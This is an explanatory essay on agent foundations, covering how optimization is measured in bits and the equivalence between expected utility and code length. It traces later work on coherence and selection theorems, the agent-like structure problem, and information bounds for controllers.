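*Optimisation Measures* measures disturbance by KL divergence. If p is the default distribution, the score for an improvement is the smallest D_KL(p||q) over distributions q that are at least as good as the one the act produced. When an act makes things worse, the score is minus the smallest disturbance needed to get back to the default expected utility. Only the order of the expected utilities matters, so changing the utility scale has no effect. The score also satisfies the other conditions except convex-linearity.

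In localdeity's first example, the default probability of a liked state is 75%. Raising it to 87.5% scores 0.083 bits, and raising it to 99% scores 0.861. The second improvement is about twice as large in expected utility but scores about ten times as many bits. Making a liked state certain scores infinitely many bits, because q then gives zero probability to states that p allows. With the two distributions in the opposite order, certainty would score 0.415 bits, the same as the shrinkage of the state space. Garrabrant's idea allows other measures of disturbance, so the score for making this very easy target certain can be less than half a bit or infinite, depending on the measure.

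MacDermott and his co-author compared the result to "a notion of entropy without a notion of information". It scores a whole distribution, but that score is not an average of scores for single outcomes.

### Is an ordering enough?

In 2012, Alex Altair, who studies the foundations of optimization, tried to build a measure from utility. He divided the rate of change of expected utility by the absolute value of expected utility. This fails the third condition, as noted in the sequel. A rise from 1 to 1.5 is a 50% improvement, but adding 9 to every utility makes it a rise from 10 to 10.5, or 5%.

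Altair later argued that optimization doesn't involve a utility function, and that a system optimizes if its state moves up an ordering over time. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he gave an example with five states, from A, the worst, to E, the best. An agent may have to choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. To choose, it needs to know how much better some states are than others. Natural selection never involves such a choice, so on Altair's view it can optimize without a utility function.

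His definition identifies the direction of optimization but not the amount. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a wiki page that develops the same approach, acknowledges that we generally cannot tell from an ordering alone which of two systems is optimizing more strongly. We typically need more structure for that, such as a probability measure or a utility function.

Measuring optimization with probabilities raises the question of whose probabilities to use. Garrett Baker objected that learning how an optimizer works makes its results less surprising, which seems to make them less optimized. Another commenter replied with the example of a room-tidying robot. If a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot achieves 11 bits of optimization by tidying it. Being certain that the robot will succeed doesn't change this figure, because the probability is for a room without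 the robot.

The reply answers Baker's objection, but somebody still has to specify the default. In the building example, the default could be an empty site, an idle builder or a less skilled builder, and each would give a different number of bits.

### Bits and effort

localdeity also doubted that bits measure the effort or cost of optimization. Typing 100 chosen digits picks out one of 10^100 possibilities, which is about 332 bits. Raising one's net worth to a trillion dollars, from somewhere between nothing and that amount, picks out one of about 10^12 whole-dollar values, or 40 bits. The typing is far easier.

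In another example, a wall has ten rows of ten cubbyholes, and there are ten heavy rocks to put in them. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, another in the left column, and a third in the top row. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to place ten identical rocks in 100 holes, so each person's target takes 44 bits to specify. But filling the top row takes much more lifting than filling the bottom one.

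Wentworth answered that X was too small in this example. Energy is limited and has many uses, so energy used to lift rocks can't also be used to shorten the description of something else. The top row therefore leaves other descriptions longer than they could have been. We would count those extra bits if X included the rest of the world that the energy could affect. He noted that coherence theorems, which derive expected utility from consistent choices, rely on such a resource as a measuring stick.

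localdeity replied with an example from thermodynamics. A charged battery has relatively few possible states, while the waste heat from using it has many. Someone who spends the energy turning a huge stone die to a chosen face may therefore leave the world with more possible states than someone who saves it, even though turning the die costs more. A third person could spend the same energy on arranging 1,000 small dice. If only the upper faces matter, the large die accounts for 2.585 bits and the small ones for 2,585.

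Wentworth's answer explains why the optimizer loses something by lifting things to the top row, but it doesn't make bits a measure of effort. The hidden loss depends on what else the energy could have achieved and how much the optimizer would have valued it. With a different M2, the same lifting would mean a different loss in bits.

Yudkowsky had already distinguished his measure from the effort a search takes. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared a program that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak in a mountain range. The second seems more powerful, even if a random search would be equally likely to find either summit. Yudkowsky replied that the commenter was asking about that effort, which depends on the searcher as well as the target. His measure deliberately leaves out the shape of the landscape.

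### When more is always better

Daniel Kokotajlo asked how bits could represent a utility function with no upper limit. Someone who wants as many paperclips as possible can always do better, but a code length cannot fall below zero. Any M2 seems to have a state with the shortest code, which would be a best possible world.

Rohin Shah suggested thinking about the size of the world. A world with room for more paperclips takes more bits to describe before anyone optimizes it, so there are more bits to save. Suppose utility is the number of paperclips, α = 1, and the world can hold at most ten. Z is then 2,047, so a world with no paperclips has a code length of 11 bits and a full one just under 1 bit. If the limit is 1,000 paperclips, the code lengths are 1,001 bits and about 1 bit.

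Shah's explanation works for any finite limit on the number of paperclips. To remove the limit, Wentworth used a sequence of finite models with ever higher limits. The code length of a world with k paperclips is log2 Z − αk. As the limit rises, log2 Z grows towards infinity, but within each model it is the same for every k. With α = 1, a world with six paperclips therefore always has a code one bit shorter than a world with five. Wentworth dropped the infinite term and kept these differences. Information theory treats continuous quantities similarly, since specifying a real number exactly would take infinitely many bits.

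The resulting M2 is an improper distribution, meaning its total is infinite. It can still rank choices whose expected utilities are finite. But after we remove log2 Z, the remaining "code length" is −αk, which is utility multiplied by a negative number, and no actual code has these lengths.

Sonata Green found the same problem by looking at the codes directly. If her wall can hold any number of cubbyholes, each additional hole must shorten the code, but code lengths are whole numbers and cannot be negative. If the blank wall has a 100-bit code, the code cannot get any shorter after 100 holes. Wentworth referred her to his answer to Kokotajlo.

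Allowing fractional code lengths doesn't help. If infinitely many states have a utility of at least c, each contributes at least 2^(αc) to Z, so Z is infinite. Z can therefore be finite only if utilities fall without bound along the list of states, whatever its order. When more is always better, every state after the first is better than the first, so no choice of α can produce a proper M2.

An upper limit on utility would not be enough to make Z finite. If n paperclips have utility 1 − 1/2^n, utility never reaches 1, but every state still adds at least 1 to Z. Wentworth made the same point with a utility of exactly 1 for every number of paperclips. Kokotajlo had asked whether the post assumed that utility is bounded above and below. With infinitely many states, that assumption would guarantee an infinite Z.

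Utility must fall without bound for Z to be finite, but that isn't always enough. If state n has utility −log2 n, Z is the sum of 1/n^α, which is infinite for α = 1 but about 1.645 for α = 2. So the scale factor α can determine whether M2 is a probability distribution, even though it has no effect on the optimizer's choices.

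## What has the equivalence contributed to the theory of agents?

Wentworth hoped the equivalence would lead to better foundations for the theory of agents. It has given later researchers a convenient way to state some of their problems, but the main theorems in the area come from other methods.

### Coherence without money

A coherence theorem is an argument that an agent that never wastes resources must act as if it maximizes expected utility. Suppose a traveller would pay a dollar to swap a trip to Amsterdam for one to Bangkok, another dollar to swap Bangkok for Cardiff, and a third to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. After all three swaps, she has her original trip and three dollars less. No utility function fits her choices, and the lost money shows that they are wasteful.

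Wentworth wanted coherence theorems based on information alone, with negentropy in place of money. Negentropy is the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum, so a charged battery has some and loses it as it runs down. Such theorems could apply to a bacterium, which uses up negentropy but has no money. He also hoped for better foundations for the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on.

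A coherence theorem derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from the trades it accepts, much as an analyst can use stock option prices to infer the probabilities the market gives to future share prices. Wentworth's 2021 proof instead starts with a utility function and M1, and rewrites the utility function as a code. It involves no trades and no resource, so it doesn't explain why an agent would have a utility function. Wentworth returned to the missing resource in a 2022 essay on the "measuring stick of utility" problem. He had also suggested that Alex Turner's theorems, which show that most goals call for similar power-seeking actions, might lead to a substitute for money.

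### A "very weak" selection theorem

In autumn 2021, Wentworth made the equivalence part of a wider search for selection theorems. One existing example is the Kelly criterion. If traders make a series of independent bets and can bet up to their whole wealth each time, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth have the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1. The theorem predicts which traders will end up with most of the money, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to want to maximize expected log wealth.

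Wentworth called the equivalence a "(very weak)" selection theorem. It lets us represent a goal as either a utility function or a code, but doesn't restrict what the agent observes, how it acts or which physical object it is. There may be no agent, as with the marble sinking through honey. He added that the equivalence could describe the selection process itself, such as evolution, instead of the agents it produces.

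Wentworth was more hopeful about what the equivalence implies for the inputs to goals. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), he observed that coherence theorems give utilities only to outcomes an agent can bet on. People also care about things that no bet could settle, such as whether a friendship is sincere. The X in the equivalence can be any variable in a model, and Wentworth considered such variables the right kind of input for human goals. He thought the link to compression could plausibly help prove a selection theorem.

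The same essay describes a kind of agent that the equivalence doesn't fit. Wentworth expected the goals of many real agents to resemble those of a committee, with several utility functions instead of one. If two builders can each veto a change of plan, and one prefers plan A while the other prefers plan B, they keep whichever plan they started with. A code could represent this as a tie between the plans, but then a small improvement to plan A that pleased both builders would break the tie. The builders would still refuse to switch from plan B to the improved plan A if plan B's supporter still preferred plan B, so no single M2 describes their choices.

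### The rock that optimizes itself

The equivalence is the third of eight essays in *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*. The fourth, *Optimization at a Distance* (2022), deals with a problem that the freedom to choose M2 creates. If we draw a boundary around a rock, call everything that crosses it an action, and choose a code with short strings for whatever the rock does, the rock counts as a successful optimizer of its own behavior.

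Wentworth's solution was to consider only optimization of things far from the system. He represented the world as a network of causes and effects, in which two parts are far apart if many layers lie between them. For instance, when someone plans a party, the state of the world at each moment before the party is one layer. A bacterium that swims towards food also counts as optimizing something far away, because it affects its own future state, which is far away in time.

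Distance also helps to define actions and observations. Air molecules constantly bump into a person's hair, but most of these collisions affect distant events only through a few summary quantities such as temperature. Distant parts of a network affect each other only through information that survives almost perfectly from layer to layer, a result Wentworth calls the Telephone Theorem. He therefore defined an agent's actions and observations as the information that survives in each direction. Moving the agent's boundary a little, for example to include a driver's car, then makes hardly any difference.

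When Adam Shimi first suggested that distance matters, Wentworth objected that we can always convert a goal about distant things into one about nearby things by giving each action the expected utility of its distant results. The builder's preference for a house, for example, becomes a utility of 1.5 for plan A and 1.4 for plan B. Wentworth later realized that the conversion doesn't always work in reverse. If two ways of swinging a hammer lead to the same probabilities over final sites, no utility function over final sites can favour one of them, but a utility function over arm movements can.

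Considering only distant outcomes doesn't remove the freedom to choose a code. In 2024, Wentworth published a toy coherence theorem about policies that maximize utility over a distant outcome, and recommended the 2021 post as an important complement. He explained that the new theorem adds a system that does the optimizing, which the post had left out. A critic replied that we can take any system, find its long-range effects and devise a code that gives them the shortest descriptions. The critic argued that since everything is an optimizer under some code, an AI's danger comes from how closely its code resembles ours.

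The critic is right about single outcomes, but no M2 can give a wide spread of outcomes a short expected code length. Suppose a room is equally likely to end up in any of 1,024 arrangements, whether or not it contains a rock. The entropy is 10 bits, and expected code length can't be lower than entropy, so it is at least 10 bits under every M2. A robot that always leaves the room in the same tidy arrangement can bring the expected code length close to zero under a suitable M2. Requiring success from many starting points therefore rules out the rock, but not a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever we drop it.

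### Behavior and structure

Wentworth wanted to know when optimization requires a particular kind of mechanism. In 2022, Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise theorem on this question, with a full proof. The theorem would show that if a system steers distant parts of the world into a relatively small set of states, it very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. A disproof together with a proof of a weaker theorem would also qualify. The bounty was to shrink to zero over about a year.

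Wentworth set out the conditions for a solution in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). He added that the steering has to be robust, a word missing from Kwa's version. By "search" he meant a part of the system that takes any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan. This part must be largely isolated from the rest of the system, exchanging only goals and plans with it. The world model must be similarly self-contained, taking in observations and answering the search process's queries.

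Proofs of behavioral equivalence do not count under Wentworth's rules. This excludes the standard coherence theorems, which show only that an agent acts as if it had a utility function, and the Good Regulator theorem, a 1970 result that supposedly shows that every good regulator must model the system it controls.

The 2021 equivalence fails for the same reason. Suppose one builder plans each house by imagining the results of her actions, while another looks up the correct movement in an enormous table. If they always make the same movements, they have the same M1 and the same expected code length under every M2, so we can't use the equivalence to tell them apart.

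A theorem about structure would have to exclude the table in some other way, perhaps by limiting the length of the agent's program. A table needs a separate entry for every possible history. With one binary observation per step, it needs more than a million entries after 20 steps, whereas a planner's program can stay short. This argument also uses description length, but of the agent rather than the world.

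Commenters on Wentworth's essay proposed several counterexamples. In one, a virus steers a large population into coughing without having a model of anything. The reply was that a virus that doesn't evolve will eventually fail as immune systems and vaccines adapt, so its steering isn't robust. If it does evolve, the planning might belong to natural selection, and it is unclear whether natural selection has a world model.

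Another commenter described an agent that has no separate world model but still plans well. It repeatedly samples possible models, scores each one against the evidence, and adjusts its plan slightly to suit each model in proportion to its score. Over time it should reach the same plan as an agent that first works out its beliefs and then searches for a plan. The commenter conceded that the agent without a separate model would generally need more computation, and suggested trying to prove that the most efficient agents separate modelling from planning. This claim would be weaker than Kwa's, but could still apply to systems that evolution or training selects for efficiency.

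### Entropy and information

A more modest aim is to show that a good optimizer must have information about its surroundings. Wentworth had conjectured this in the comments on the 2021 post. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd had already proved a similar result for entropy in papers from 2000 and 2004. Alfred Harwood brought their result to the attention of alignment researchers in a December 2025 essay. He cites Wentworth's split of expected utility into entropy and a divergence as one reason to treat a reduction in entropy as a form of optimization.

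Let S be the state of the system at the start, A the controller's action and X the final state. The mutual information I(S;A) is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the starting state. A "blind" controller acts independently of S, so its mutual information is zero. The theorem is

H(S) − H(X) ≤ B + I(S;A),

where H is entropy and B is the largest reduction in entropy that a blind controller can achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of reduction beyond B therefore requires at least one bit of information.

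The sequel, *Proof Explained*, goes through the argument. Consider only the occasions when the controller takes a particular action a. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind controller that always takes a would do, so it reduces entropy by at most B. Averaging over all the actions gives

H(S|A) − H(X|A) ≤ B.

Not knowing the action cannot reduce uncertainty about the final state, so H(X) is at least H(X|A). The theorem follows from replacing H(X|A) with H(X) and adding I(S;A) to both sides, since I(S;A) equals H(S) − H(S|A).

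*Proof Explained* illustrates this with a guessing game. A computer picks a string of five binary digits and the controller enters a guess. A correct guess changes the string to 00000, and a wrong one leaves it unchanged. Here B is 1 bit, which a blind controller achieves by always guessing 11111 when the string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111. If all 32 strings are equally likely, a controller that sees the first four digits and guesses that the last is 1 reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. By the theorem, it must have at least 1.17 bits of information. It has 4, so the theorem's lower bound can be far below the amount of information a controller has.

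B has to cover every starting distribution, even when we know the actual one. Suppose a wrong guess now replaces the string with a random one other than 00000, and the system starts with one of two equally likely strings. A controller that knows which one it is removes the single bit of entropy. The best blind controller guesses right half the time and raises the entropy to 3.48 bits. From the same start, one bit of information therefore lowers the final entropy by 3.48 bits. The theorem still holds because B is zero in this game, a value that a blind controller achieves when only one starting string is possible.

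### Why the bound fails for code length

*Proof Explained* ends with the question of whether a similar theorem holds for expected utility. By Wentworth's equivalence, such a theorem would replace each entropy with an expected code length under a fixed M2. Commenters tried this replacement and found that the information term drops out, so the remaining bound gives no information about what the controller knows.

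For example, in the original guessing game, suppose M2 assigns probability 1/2 to 00000 and splits the rest equally among the other 31 strings. The code length is then 1 bit for 00000 and 5.95 bits for each other string, so every correct guess of a string other than 00000 saves 4.95 bits.

| Controller | Start | Information | Fall in entropy | Fall in expected code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 11111 | Any string | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
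| Sees four digits | Any string | 4 | 2.17 | 2.48 |
| Sees all five digits | Any string | 5 | 5 | 4.80 |
| Always guesses 11111 | 00000 or 11111 | 0 | 1 | 2.48 |
| Always guesses 11111 | Certainly 11111 | 0 | 0 | 4.95 |

The controller in the last row achieves the largest possible fall in code length without any information, because the starting state happens to suit its guess. A blind controller can always do this for some starting distribution when the goal is expected utility, which is linear in the probabilities. The average improvement is a weighted average over pairs of starting states and actions, so it cannot exceed the improvement for the best pair, and a blind controller achieves that maximum if the system is certain to start in the right state. This doesn't work for entropy, because a system that is certain to start in one state has no entropy to remove. The proof of the theorem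 relies on entropy being concave, which means that the entropy of a mixture of distributions is at least the average of their entropies. One commenter mistakenly attributed the difference between entropy and expected utility to entropy being convex.

Fixing the starting distribution restores the value of information, as the first three rows show. But no bound can match bits of code length to bits of information one for one, because doubling α doubles every reduction in code length without changing the information. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a weaker bound. If the best and worst outcomes differ in utility by R, I bits of information can raise expected utility by at most R × √(0.347 × I) over what the best blind controller achieves. With R = 1, for example, 0.02 bits can add at most 0.083.

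In 2026, a fellow at Dovetail Research, a group that studies the foundations of agency, proved a related theorem about matching a goal distribution. It measures failure by D_KL(goal||outcome), averaged over the possible circumstances, and compares controllers in the same environment. Suppose the chance of rain is 50%, and the goal is to go out with an umbrella if it rains and without one if it doesn't. Without information about the weather, the best policy under this measure is to decide by coin toss, which leaves a divergence of 1 bit. Someone who always achieves the goal must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem gives no useful bound here, because a person who always stays at home also makes the outcome certain, without knowing the weather. But the new theorem reverses the direction of the divergence in Wentworth's decomposition and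 needs a correction term when the match is imperfect, so it is not the missing theorem about expected utility.

### World models by other routes

Other researchers have asked how much an agent's choices reveal about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) describes an observer who initially considers all possible environments equally likely. If there are n states and m actions, learning which deterministic policy is optimal gives the observer exactly n log2 m bits of information about the environment, for a very broad class of rewards. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits. The figure comes from the number of possible policies, m^n, each of which is optimal in an equal share of the environments, so it would be the same whether the agent plans its actions or looks them up in a table.

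Jonathan Richens and colleagues showed in 2025 that one can recover a model of the environment from the policy of a sufficiently competent agent. According to Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), their result assumes that the agent observes the full state of the environment and performs well even on the goals it handles worst. Nayebi replaced the second assumption with good average performance and allowed the agent to randomize its choices.

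His method turns questions about the environment into bets. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time. Before 100 pushes, it must bet on either "at most k openings" or "more than k openings", and it succeeds if it makes the pushes and the result matches its bet. An ideal robot bets on "more than k" for every k from 0 to 69 and switches at 70. Without watching the door, an observer can count the 70 bets on "more", subtract a half and divide by 100 to get 0.695, close to the true probability.

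Nayebi measured an agent's regret as the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best achievable rate. If one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the agent picks the other side 10% of the time, it succeeds 74% of the time, so its regret is 1 − 0.74/0.8, or 7.5%. An agent with low regret therefore can't often choose the wrong side of a bet with a clear favourite. This limits the average error in the observer's estimates over many bets, and the limit tightens as the number of attempts per bet grows. With only one attempt per bet, an agent can do well without an accurate model.

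Richens and colleagues had left open the harder case of an agent that sees only part of its environment. Different hidden states can look the same, so an observer can't always recover the underlying probabilities. Nayebi proved that the agent's memory must still distinguish between histories that call for clearly different bets. For example, if the robot has seen someone lock the door, it must retain some trace of this to bet well later. He also showed that tests that fall into separate blocks favour organizing information into modules. These results apply only to distinctions that the tests depend on.

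This comes closer to what Wentworth asked for, since he ruled out solutions that assume an environment with no hidden state. It also constrains the agent's memory as well as its behavior. But it doesn't establish that the agent has a separate search process, and a table indexed by the whole history would retain every distinction the tests require. Nayebi credits Wentworth's 2021 work with the "selection-style" form of argument, but his proofs use bets and regret, not the equivalence between utility and code length.
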